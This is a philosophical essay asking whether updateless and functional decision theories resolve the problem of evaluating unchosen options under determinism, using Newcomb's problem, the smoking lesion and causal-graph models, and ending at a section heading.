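# Caused choices in decision theory: whether logical and updateless theories resolve the problem or move it

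## A choice that is both caused and open to deliberation

Decision theory is the study of what an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. The standard advice is to work out what follows from each option and take the one with the best results. But the agent is part of the physical world, and her choice is an event with causes that were in place long before she began to think. If those causes settle what she will do, she was never going to take any of the other options. Philosophers have long argued over whether such an agent is free. Decision theorists face the narrower problem of explaining what she is comparing her actual choice with.

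In 2009 Wei Dai proposed that an agent should follow whichever policy (a rule that assigns an action to each observation she might make) looks best before she takes any observation into account. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that she should choose as if she were determining the output of the computation she carries out. Yudkowsky and Soares developed the second idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent who reasons this way is under no delusion, or at least no worse a delusion than a deterministic agent who follows the standard causal theory. Such theories may remove the difficulty or only move it.

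### Determinism, hypotheticals and Newcomb's problem

Determinism is the thesis that the past state of the world and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later, including choices. This definition does not mention causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that philosophers usually keep determinism and causation apart. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) gives an exact version, on which a complete and true description of any opening stretch of history, together with all the true laws, entails every other truth with metaphysical necessity. This means that there is no possible way for the description and the laws to be true and the other truth false. The opening stretch can end long before there were people, so if determinism is true, history up to that point and the laws together fix what somebody has for lunch today. Nobody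 knows whether determinism is true. Dorr calls it a live possibility that many physicists take seriously, and it would be awkward if rational choice made sense only on the assumption that determinism is false.

Most decision theorists rank options by expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much she wants it, weights the number by how probable the outcome is if she takes the option, and adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

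EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical for a. A hypothetical is the situation an agent imagines in order to judge an option, whether or not she will take it. Almost all the disagreement is about the hooked arrow, that is, about how to build the hypothetical. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an option by the outcomes to expect on learning that one has taken it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an option by what taking it would cause. Both make the probabilities depend on the option, and on CDT, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the dependence has to be causal and not merely evidential.

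The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and philosophers have argued over since 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

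An agent who follows EDT takes one box, because learning that she had done so would make it 99% likely that the closed box holds the million. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing $11,000. An agent who follows CDT takes both, because the closed box is already full or empty, and either way the other box adds $1,000. Their valuations differ because they imagine the option they reject differently, not because either has miscalculated.

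### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty does not need a predictor, or money. *Decision-making under determinism*, a short philosophical essay, uses an agent who can raise or lower her arm, and something even simpler will do here. Suppose that an agent is wondering whether to raise her hand, and that in fact she will keep it down. Four claims about her are each easy to accept:

1. The past and the laws of nature together entail that she keeps her hand down.
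2. To judge the option of raising it, she needs a coherent situation in which she raises it, that is, one in which she does not also keep it down.
3. In that situation the past and the laws are just as they actually are.
4. Logic and mathematics hold in that situation too, so that whatever follows from the things true in it is also true in it.

By claim 2, there is a situation in which her hand goes up and does not stay down. By claim 3, the actual past and laws hold in that situation. By claim 1, they entail that her hand stays down, and by claim 4, whatever they entail also holds there. So her hand stays down in that situation, which contradicts claim 2.

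Any three of the claims are consistent. The problem arises only for the options she passes over, and she needs those to make a comparison. The option she takes raises no problem, because the actual world is a coherent situation in which she keeps her hand down.

People tend to hold claim 3 without noticing. *Decision-making under determinism* gives the reason for it. If an agent's twin faced a similar choice yesterday, her raising her arm may be evidence that the twin raised one too, but she can't control what the twin did, so she should hold it fixed while she weighs her options. The same goes for the rest of the past and for the laws. Each is plainly outside her control, yet together they entail a fact that she took to be up to her. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* contains a refined version of the claim, on which an agent should judge an option by what happens in possible worlds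 that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect, assuming that the option is compatible with those facts. If determinism is true and the unaffected facts include the past and the laws, that assumption holds for only one option.

Dorr presents a closely related argument about someone who did not blink at a certain moment. Its premises are that if she had blinked, some true description of early history would still have been true (Past), every law would still have been true (Laws), and anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true (Closure). Given determinism, these premises imply that everything actually true would still have been true, including that she did not blink. Past and Laws make up claim 3, and Closure is claim 4.

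Dorr thinks it goes too far to accept the result and say that, in a deterministic world, it makes no sense to ask what would have happened otherwise. I cannot see a good answer to his example.

Someone with a full description of a domino layout can tell which dominoes would ring a bell if they fell, and she can do this equally well whether or not the dominoes obey deterministic laws. It is implausible that she is always wrong in the deterministic case. Dorr keeps the laws and gives up Past.

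A more natural reply is that the agent does not know which option the past and the laws entail, so both are open as far as she can tell. That is true of nearly every real choice, and it explains how she can begin to deliberate, but it does not tell her what value to put on the option she will not take. In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) argues from this problem that if the basic intuitions behind CDT are right, then a deliberating agent in a deterministic world is trying to estimate two unknown values, one of which is undefined, and an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate at all.

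The main theories supply a value anyway, and each pays for it with one or more of the four claims:

- EDT gives up claim 3, since an agent who supposes that she has raised her hand lets her beliefs about the past or the laws shift to fit, as they would if she learned that she had raised it.
- CDT, in its usual forms, gives up claim 3 at a single point: the agent keeps the past up to the moment of choice and puts the act in by hand, against the laws that would have produced a different one.
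- Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's theory of 2010, and its successor functional decision theory (FDT) give up claim 4, because the agent imagines that a function has an output which, as a matter of logic, it does not have.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai's theory, loosens claim 3 for whatever the agent has observed, and it puts pressure on claim 4 as well if a fixed computation settles which policy she adopts.

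FDT also gives up part of claim 3. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT imagines the earlier prediction changing along with the output of her decision function.

Claim 2 has had fewer challengers. *Decision-making under determinism* considers whether an agent could judge her options without imagining situations in which she takes them, by drawing up a table of states and options and writing an outcome in each cell. But one cell then pairs raising her hand with a state that entails she keeps it down, and it is hard to say what else is true in that case or how good its outcome is.

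Giving up claim 4 is a larger step than it may seem. Philosophers already had doubts about Closure for impossible suppositions, since it would seem to imply that if someone were a poached egg, every proposition would be true. Dorr avoids these doubts by restricting the principle to finite sets of premises and to suppositions that are possible in themselves. The restricted principle is still enough for his argument because blinking is possible, as is raising a hand. But it is impossible for a function to give an output other than the one it gives, so the restricted principle does not cover that supposition. Someone who reasons from that supposition therefore escapes the contradiction but loses the ordinary guide to what else would be true.

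### Chance and the predictor

The tension does not depend only on claim 1, and it can remain even if physics is not deterministic. Chance events might occur elsewhere in the universe while the past and the laws still settle this particular choice. Even if the choice itself is partly a matter of chance, a good enough predictor brings the tension back.

If a perfect predictor has predicted that the agent will take both boxes, her prediction and its correctness together entail that the agent takes both. An agent who imagines taking only one box must therefore imagine either that the predictor made a different prediction or that she was wrong. The prediction plays the role that the past played in the case of the raised hand, and the predictor's accuracy plays the role of the laws.

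If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the contradiction disappears but a conflict remains. Let p be the probability that the closed box is full, and suppose that the agent holds p fixed whichever option she imagines. The predictor is then right with probability p when she imagines one-boxing and 1 − p when she imagines two-boxing. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.99. She can hold fixed the contents of the box or the reliability of the predictor, but not both. Causal decision theorists will answer that a track record is not a law of nature, and that the agent may imagine the predictor making a mistake. That may be true, but she still has to decide which facts to keep in a hypothetical, and indeterminism does not settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when the agent is nondeterministic, or the predictor's model of her is imperfect, the interdependence between them is "weakened,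 but not eliminated".

### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion about determined agents comes from treating four different questions as one.

The causes of a choice are facts about the actual world. The agent keeps her hand down because of her upbringing, the state of her brain and, presumably, her deliberation. Determinism does not imply that this deliberation has no effect on what she does. Even a complete list of the causes would contain no information about the merits of raising her hand.

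Whether a claim about what would have happened otherwise is true depends on context. In an example Dorr borrows, someone standing at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement can truly say that if he had jumped, he would have been killed. In another conversation he can truly say that if he had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net, but he cannot truly say both at once. According to *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024), the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that, under deterministic laws, any difference in the present would require either a violation of the laws or a change in the distant past. Accepting that the past would have been different does not commit us to saying that the agent would have caused the difference. Wolfgang Schwarz considers the view that the past depends counterfactually but not causally on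 present choices, and asks why such a dependence should count in favour of an act if nothing good happens as a result of it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents to show why it is hard for a physical agent to work out its alternatives. Alexei plays a video game from outside. The game is a function from his button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can ask what each input would yield and pick the best. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her action is one more fact about that environment. She only ever takes one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better than the rest. Even with a correct account of counterfactuals, she would still need a procedure for getting from a model of the world that includes her to a separate hypothetical for each action.

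The truth about what would have happened need not settle which hypotheticals should rationally guide an agent. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) argue that a counterfactual can be true and still give the agent no reason to act. In their example, a woman can bet on a fact about the past that, given the laws of nature, determines that she will not bet. She might win if she bet, but they call it wishful to bet for that reason, since she could win only in a world with different laws.

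Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat hypotheticals as tools, like notes on scratch paper, that need not describe any possible world. If they are right, claim 2 is too demanding, and an agent can do well with a hypothetical that would prove incoherent if she examined it closely. She would still need a way to tell useful hypotheticals from misleading ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from the impossible suppositions their own theory requires.

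## What would count as a resolution

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this gap counts heavily against FDT. They accept that it is the theory's main drawback compared with CDT, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a small part of this skill, since she only has to work out how things like a predictor's forecast would differ if her own decision function had a different output. They add that she can follow FDT without accepting any particular doctrine of free will.

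The agent can follow a procedure without a theory of free will, and the procedure may serve her well. That doesn't mean it explains how she can weigh an option she was never going to take. Whether it has to explain this depends on what we want from a resolution.

### Dissolving a question and answering it

Years before FDT, Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for resolving a philosophical question in his 2008 essay *Dissolving the Question*. His example is whether a tree that falls where nobody can hear it makes a sound. Someone can answer yes or no, or refute the question by showing that the two sides expect exactly the same experiences, but neither response explains why the question seemed worth arguing about. On Yudkowsky's account, dissolving the question means describing the mental process that produces the puzzlement, in steps that are not themselves puzzling. He then asks readers, as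 an exercise, to describe the mental algorithm that would give rise to the debate over free will, without arguing for either side.

In *Thou Art Physics*, from the same year, he asks how our choices can control the future if it is already determined. The agent is part of the physical world, so the agent and physics do not compete to produce the future. He suggests that people who hear that physics fixes the future picture "Me" and "Physics" as two competing causes, which would leave nothing for me to do if physics produced all of it.

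This is a good diagnosis of fatalism, the view that deliberating is pointless because the outcome is fixed. It does not help with the four claims about the raised hand, since none of them treats the agent and physics as opposed.

Demski and Garrabrant consider another easy answer, that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just invent them. They reply that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something in the real world to reach their decisions, and we don't yet understand what. They suspect that the problem looks easy to people who write down decision problems because those people stand outside them. Such a person has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so she can try different agents and see which does best. Emmy is inside her world and has to make that division herself, which they think is most of the difficulty.

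Yudkowsky treats any lingering dissatisfaction as a sign that a question remains. This is a useful warning, but feeling satisfied proves little, and he himself says that people can believe they have finished when they have only refuted a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the FDT agent to imagine changes in all and only those things that depend on the output of her decision procedure, but for the moment they "bracket the question of exactly how she achieves this feat of imagination". FDT is therefore unfinished by Yudkowsky's standard, since on his 2008 view this feat is what needs to be explained.

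### Four tests

A theory resolves the problem if it removes the difficulty, but only moves it if an equivalent difficulty remains in another part of the theory. The tests below for telling these apart come from demands that authors on different sides have made, though none of those authors proposes the whole set.

1. Does any step of the method still rely on a possibility that the facts exclude?
2. Does something other than the answer one wants fix the hypotheticals?
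3. Could a physical agent carry out the method?
4. Is the difficulty that remains smaller than the original one, or at least one that every rival shares?

A theory that has the agent compare decisions instead of bodily movements only moves the problem to an event a second or so earlier. If the past and the laws entail that she keeps her hand down, they also entail the decision that leads to it, so deciding to raise her hand is as impossible, given those facts, as raising it.

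Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, discusses a smaller puzzle that does have a solution. An agent who follows EDT takes the act with the highest expected utility given that she takes it, which seems to presuppose the choice the calculation is meant to produce. Sjölander replies that the agent's model of the expectation exists in her mind before she acts and helps cause the act. The facts about who did what, and how it turned out, come later and may match the model. This removes the circularity without supposing anything impossible.

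An act that nobody chooses is still a problem for Sjölander, because his expectation for an act is an average over the people who take it. He proves that people who follow EDT all choose the same act if they have correct beliefs about their population. If everyone were like that, nobody would take the other act, and calculating its average would involve dividing by zero.

A theory that relies on an impossible supposition may still be worth having, but its useful hypotheticals must differ from the misleading ones in some way besides giving the answer we want.

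A case with two copies of the same agent shows the danger. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her twin choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, suppose that the two are programs with identical source code, and describe two ways for one of them to imagine following a different policy. If she imagines that the code compiled differently only in her own case, the twin's choice stays the same, and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. If she imagines that the code compiled differently wherever it runs, the twin's choice changes with hers, so cooperating pays her $1,000,000 and defecting pays her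 $1,000.

Both suppositions fit everything she could observe, since the code in fact compiles the same way both times. If she picks the supposition that the twin changes too, and picks it because it makes cooperating the better choice, she can't then give that supposition as her reason for cooperating.

Yudkowsky and Soares do have a reason from outside the hypotheticals, since their main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want across a range of problems. This argument is legitimate if there is a neutral way to measure how well agents do. Sjölander complains that authors on both sides declare their theory right about Newcomb's problem without defining what it means for a theory to do well. He measures a theory by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker brought the whole population to follow it.

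In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if the policy-maker switched everyone from EDT to CDT. Provided that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, the switch gains each person x and costs her zΔ on average. CDT therefore does better only if

Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor responds at all strongly to people's decision theories, EDT wins.

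Both sides can calculate with this measure, but it is not neutral on the question at issue. It requires imagining that a policy-maker chooses people's decision theories, and if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already entail which theory each person follows. Someone who doubts that such hypotheticals make sense will also doubt that the scoring does.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare theories only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory she follows, but they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of one particular FDT agent. That agent would always lose, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems unfair to her, although it punishes people only for their actions.

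The method must be one that a physical agent could carry out, but it need not be fast. Demski and Garrabrant accept models that nobody could ever run, as long as the models help to explain something that also happens in agents that do run. They object to idealisations that leave out the problem. An example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it, and the question of what would happen if the agent, as one part of the world, behaved differently never comes up. A solution that worked only for agents of this kind would not help the woman with her hand down, however much computing power she had. UDT may face a milder form of the same objection, because it relies on an earlier self who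 could foresee every situation.

Requiring a theory with no drawbacks would be too strict, since an agent in a deterministic world has to give up at least one of the four claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue both that the remaining difficulty is manageable and that CDT has one just like it. If the second argument succeeds, the difficulty doesn't count against FDT in particular, but FDT still has to deal with it.

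### How people learn causal graphs

Moving a problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier to work on than the old one. The causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl are a good example. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Given the graph, an agent can work out what would happen if she intervened to set one variable, because only the variables downstream of it can change. This turns the question of what would happen if she acted differently into the question of which graph is correct. The mathematics of interventions doesn't answer that question, but Pearl also described how to investigate it through observation and experiment.

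Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. For simplicity, assume that one person in ten has the lesion and that exactly those people smoke. An observer will find cancer in 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, as she might if smoking were deadly. If an experimenter instead decides who smokes by tossing a coin, about a tenth of each group will have the lesion, so about 10.8% of each group will get cancer. This is strong evidence that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

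This experiment works even if determinism is true. The coin tosses may have been inevitable too, but the experimenter compares different people with different pasts, so nobody has to break a law of nature. The experimenter never sees one person, with one past, both smoke and not smoke, so an agent who follows CDT goes beyond the evidence when she imagines taking either option with her own past. The evidence can still show that the agent's causal graph is wrong.

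MacDermott and colleagues ask how agents could learn what each theory requires them to know. For EDT, watching similar agents face the same problem is enough. For CDT, an experimenter can assign acts at random, but she must do so from outside the situation, so that a predictor could not foresee the assignments. They conclude that FDT "has an epistemic problem", because no one can yet say how, even in principle, an agent could discover what would change with the output of her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

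Their own example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe shows the limits of experiments. Both calculators compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. An experimenter could tamper with one and see that the other still displays 7336, which would show that the first doesn't cause the second's display. She could also enter many other sums in both and find that they always agree, which would be good evidence that they compute the same function. But she can't make 6288 + 1048 equal something else in half of her trials.

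If the calculators ran a common program, she could rewrite it and watch both displays change. But the calculators would then be computing a different function, and she would have discovered an ordinary causal link through the program. Calculators built by two species that had worked out arithmetic independently would share no such program, yet Yudkowsky and Soares want them to depend on the same function. Experiments can therefore support the claim that two systems compute the same function, but it is much less clear how they could support a claim about what would be different if that function gave a different output for the same input.

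Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent who experiments on herself by occasionally acting at random, to get real experience of options she would otherwise never choose. This works only if she cannot predict when it will happen, and that unpredictability distorts the results when other people are predicting her. In their example, she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, he may not foresee it, and she may profit. If she normally stole, he would notice that she was unreliable. She therefore learns about thefts that nobody could foresee, when she needs to know about thefts that result from her usual way of deciding.

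MacDermott and colleagues describe a rival to FDT that does not have this gap, an updateless version of EDT that requires only the observed correlations between policies and results. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the lesion problem. If they are right, the missing account of logical dependence is a problem specific to FDT. Even so, the agent would need evidence about the policies she rejects, and she cannot learn from correlations how well a policy works if nobody follows it.

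## The choice as evidence and the choice as an intervention

Ordinary EDT has the same trouble with options nobody takes. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence of whatever caused it, so she needs some idea of what would have caused the choices she doesn't make. A CDT agent avoids this by reasoning as if her choice had no causes.

### Reading a choice as a sign of its causes

An agent who follows EDT picks the act a with the highest value of

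E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

where V is utility and x is what she has observed. To work this out she conditions on the act: she keeps only the possibilities in which she takes it and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. This step doesn't distinguish the effects of an act from its causes. If smoking is a sign of a lesion, then supposing that she smokes makes it more likely that she has the lesion.

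Philosophers have used the smoking lesion against EDT since Brian Skyrms described it in 1980. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose again that exactly the people with the lesion smoke. A smoker then has a 1% chance of escaping cancer and a non-smoker 99%, so EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, the same values as for two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows EDT therefore refrains, although this does nothing to protect her. An agent who follows CDT keeps her probability of cancer the same whichever option she imagines, so she smokes for the extra $1,000.

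The correlation can be much weaker than this. Let s be the proportion of smokers who have the lesion and r the proportion of non-smokers who do. The probability of cancer is then 0.98(s − r) higher for smokers than for non-smokers. EDT recommends refraining whenever 980,000(s − r) is more than 1,000, which means whenever s exceeds r by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The best-known reply is the tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she chooses. Once she has noticed it, her act gives her no further information about the lesion:

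P(lesion | desire, smoke) = P(lesion | desire, refrain)

Smoking is then better by $1,000, so EDT recommends it. The agent still treats her act as evidence, but she already has all the evidence it could give her.

This is a good reply to the lesion problem, as long as the lesion works only through desires she can detect. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the problem is unfair to EDT because it requires an agent who doesn't know what she wants. They add that if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They recommend that philosophers drop the case.

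The defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows her own inclinations well enough, taking one box gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she should take both. Someone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing won't want to rely on this defence.

Self-knowledge doesn't help in every case. It doesn't in a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter in only two cases: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. Once she has received it, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites and refusing is conclusive evidence that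 she has them, so an agent who follows EDT pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Yet people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. Their willingness to pay only changes when they get the letter, and they lose $1,000 each time they get it.

### An agent who is certain what she will do

EDT has a more basic problem if the agent knows too much about herself. The usual definition of a conditional probability is

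P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

which is undefined when the act has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that in a deterministic environment, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take. EDT then has no value to offer for exactly the options that make determinism a problem.

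Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of EDT leaves out acts with probability zero. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also means that an agent who is certain what she will do must do it. If she has to choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, she can't evaluate taking the $100. So she takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be true.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Cosmic Ray problem to answer the objection that nobody should be completely certain of her own choice, since a cosmic ray might always strike her brain and change it. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny probability that a ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her.

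Suppose that the ray has a probability of one in a million, and that she gives the same probability to deciding on the $100 by herself. A ray then causes half the cases in which she takes the $100, so she values taking it at $100 − $500 = −$400 and prefers the $1. If the ray's probability stays the same, she takes the $100 only if she thinks she has more than about nine chances in a million of deciding on it by herself.

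An agent who expects to take the $100 takes it, and an agent who is sure enough that she will take the $1 takes that. Both have accurate beliefs about themselves, so neither has made a mistake by EDT's standards. A defender of EDT can correctly reply that no sensible person would start out expecting to take the $1. But the reason is that $100 is more than $1, which the agent was supposed to learn from the calculation.

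### Cutting the choice off from its causes

An agent who follows CDT needs a causal graph as well as probabilities. She picks the act with the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

where "do" marks an intervention, which sets ACT to a and deletes every arrow that points into it.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph begins with the agent's predisposition, her settled tendency to take one box or two. Arrows go from the predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the closed box, and from both the contents and the act to her payoff. With all these arrows in place, her act is evidence about the contents because both depend on her predisposition. The intervention deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the act. Her act is then connected only to her payoff, so imagining a different act doesn't change what she expects to find in the box.

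Let p be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which is $1,000 more for every value of p. If p is instead her chance of escaping cancer, the same sum tells her to smoke. The cut also deals with the Cosmic Ray problem, because deleting the arrow from the ray to the act leaves the ray as improbable as before. She takes the $100, however sure she was that she wouldn't.

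Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced, because it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. As Schwarz explains it, both camps can calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, as EDT requires, and they disagree only about whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. The formal part of the proposal looks sound, and Huber also argues, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, that the probabilities after an intervention can be treated as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

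An intervention in this sense can have causes. In Schwarz's example, people in an experiment take a treatment because the experimenter pays them to. The payment causes their choice, but it is statistically independent of the usual reason for taking the treatment, concern for one's health. A causally determined choice could therefore be an intervention, as long as its causes were statistically independent of the predisposition the predictor examined.

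The agent in Newcomb's problem has good reason to think that her choice isn't an intervention. If people's final choices were independent of what the predictor saw, the predictor wouldn't be right 99% of the time. So if CDT requires her to believe that her choice is an intervention, that belief is probably false. It is more plausible to treat the cut as a rule about which facts to keep in a hypothetical, but then the rule needs some other justification.

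It is also unclear where to cut the causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate description of a physical agent contains neurons or transistors, but no single item called "the action". Suppose a computer might overheat, and some of its options take more computation to reach than others. A graph that starts with the finished action leaves out the heat the computer produced while reaching it.

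### What the cut does to a deterministic model

A recent proposal to rebuild decision theory on structural equation models makes it easier to see what the cut involves. Sjölander gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and an "error term", which stands for all the causes that the model leaves out. For a version of the lesion problem in which smoking may also cause cancer, the equations are:

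- G := f_G(ε_G), for whether the agent has the lesion
- A := f_A(G, ε_A), for whether she smokes
- Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y), for whether she gets cancer
- U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U), for her utility

An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, written ε. Given ε, the equations determine everything about her, including whether she smokes. The model includes probabilities only because ε differs from person to person.

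To find out what would happen if she acted differently, Sjölander deletes the equation for A and puts the value a into the others. Her utility is then

U(a, ε) = f_U(a, f_Y(G(ε), a, ε_Y), ε_U)

This gives a definite answer for both acts, although ε and the original equations allow only one of them. It requires dropping the equation that determines her act. If that equation reflects a law of nature, dropping it is the only way in which CDT departs from the actual laws.

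An experimenter can override that equation for other people, but a deliberating agent can't override it for herself in the same way, because the equation describes what her deliberation will lead her to do.

Sjölander uses the model to propose a new theory, personal decision theory, on which each agent maximises her own U(a, ε) instead of an average for the population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. If everyone follows CDT with correct beliefs about the averages, they all smoke, and 40% of them are worse off than if they had not. Nobody is worse off in this way if they all follow the personal theory with correct beliefs about themselves. Sjölander proves that his theory does best by his measure if the relevant beliefs are correct and people's decision theories affect their utility only through their acts. The second condition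 fails in Newcomb's problem, because an agent's theory can affect the prediction. The personal theory recommends taking both boxes in that problem.

He also says that it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because an act brings her the same utility whether she chooses it or someone else imposes it. This holds for the act she takes, but her ε never leads her to choose the other act, so the utility of that act when she chooses it is undefined. The other act has a value only under the intervention, and the model doesn't explain why a deliberating agent should care about an intervention that nobody will make.

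### Acts without probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn offers a justification for the cut that doesn't require any false beliefs about physics. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he argues that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is deciding between. His main argument is that the agent wouldn't use them. She ranks her options by their expected results, and the probability that she will take an option doesn't affect its ranking, even on EDT.

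This and the standard theory of causal graphs, which derives causal relations from probabilities, together imply that no arrows point to her acts, so they are uncaused in her model. Spohn thinks it would be silly to deny that they are caused, and perhaps determined, in an observer's model. Her graph is the observer's graph without the arrows into her present options.

Isaac Levi holds a view similar to Spohn's, under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both claim, as Levi puts it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own options have no useful role in deliberation. Neither thinks that she must be contradicting herself if she assigns them. Spohn limits the principle to the options now at issue. The agent can predict what she will choose next week by predicting the situation she will be in, and she can predict today's act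 once she has made up her mind.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, rejects Levi's view. He agrees that an agent's beliefs about what she will do play no part in justifying her act, but thinks she could not be a free agent without them. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) raises several more objections. Someone choosing a wine is uncertain what she will choose, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol. If Spohn and Levi are right, her probabilities must also vanish when she starts to deliberate and come back when she stops, although she has learned nothing that would explain either change.

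Hájek's most damaging point for CDT is that agents who have no probabilities for their own choices must also lack probabilities for some other events. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't have a probability for her worrying without having one for his going. Likewise, if he believes that a twin will choose as he does, he can't have a probability for the twin's choice without having one for his own.

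Newcomb's problem has this structure too. If the predictor is right about the agent 99% of the time, whichever way she chooses, and q is the probability that she takes one box, then

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

so any value for p fixes a value for q. An agent who has no probability for her own act can have none for the box being full. Spohn can reply that in her model an act is evidence only about its effects, so the equation doesn't apply to it. But then she has to set aside the predictor's record in her own case while accepting it in everyone else's. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where CDT gives the same advice for every p, but other problems are less forgiving.

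Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the gaps against Hájek as a normal part of changing one's mind. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and who is now pacing the garden with new evidence. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. Her confidence that the butler will strike again is also suspended. Liu and Price think the dispute is partly about what to call a "credence", since a model could keep the old 75% and mark it as out of date.

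This is a fair answer to the complaint that gaps are strange, but it is less helpful to CDT. Marple can wait for her new probability before she accuses anyone, whereas an agent who needs a probability to decide what to do can't wait until she has decided.

Spohn acknowledges that he may only have deferred the problem of free will, because the observer has the complete causal picture and the agent's picture seems to be an incomplete version of it. He replies that neither picture is more basic than the other. He argues that any good theory of how people behave has to use a theory of how they ought to decide as its ideal, much as mechanics uses frictionless motion. Even a demon who knew every physical fact would have to take up a normative point of view to say which of those facts amount to happiness or a good reason.

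This may show that we need the agent's point of view, but it doesn't show that the agent's graph is a good guide when she knows what it leaves out. An agent who has read Spohn knows that an observer would draw an arrow into her act, and in some cases she also knows that the same causes have already affected something she cares about.

### Death in Damascus

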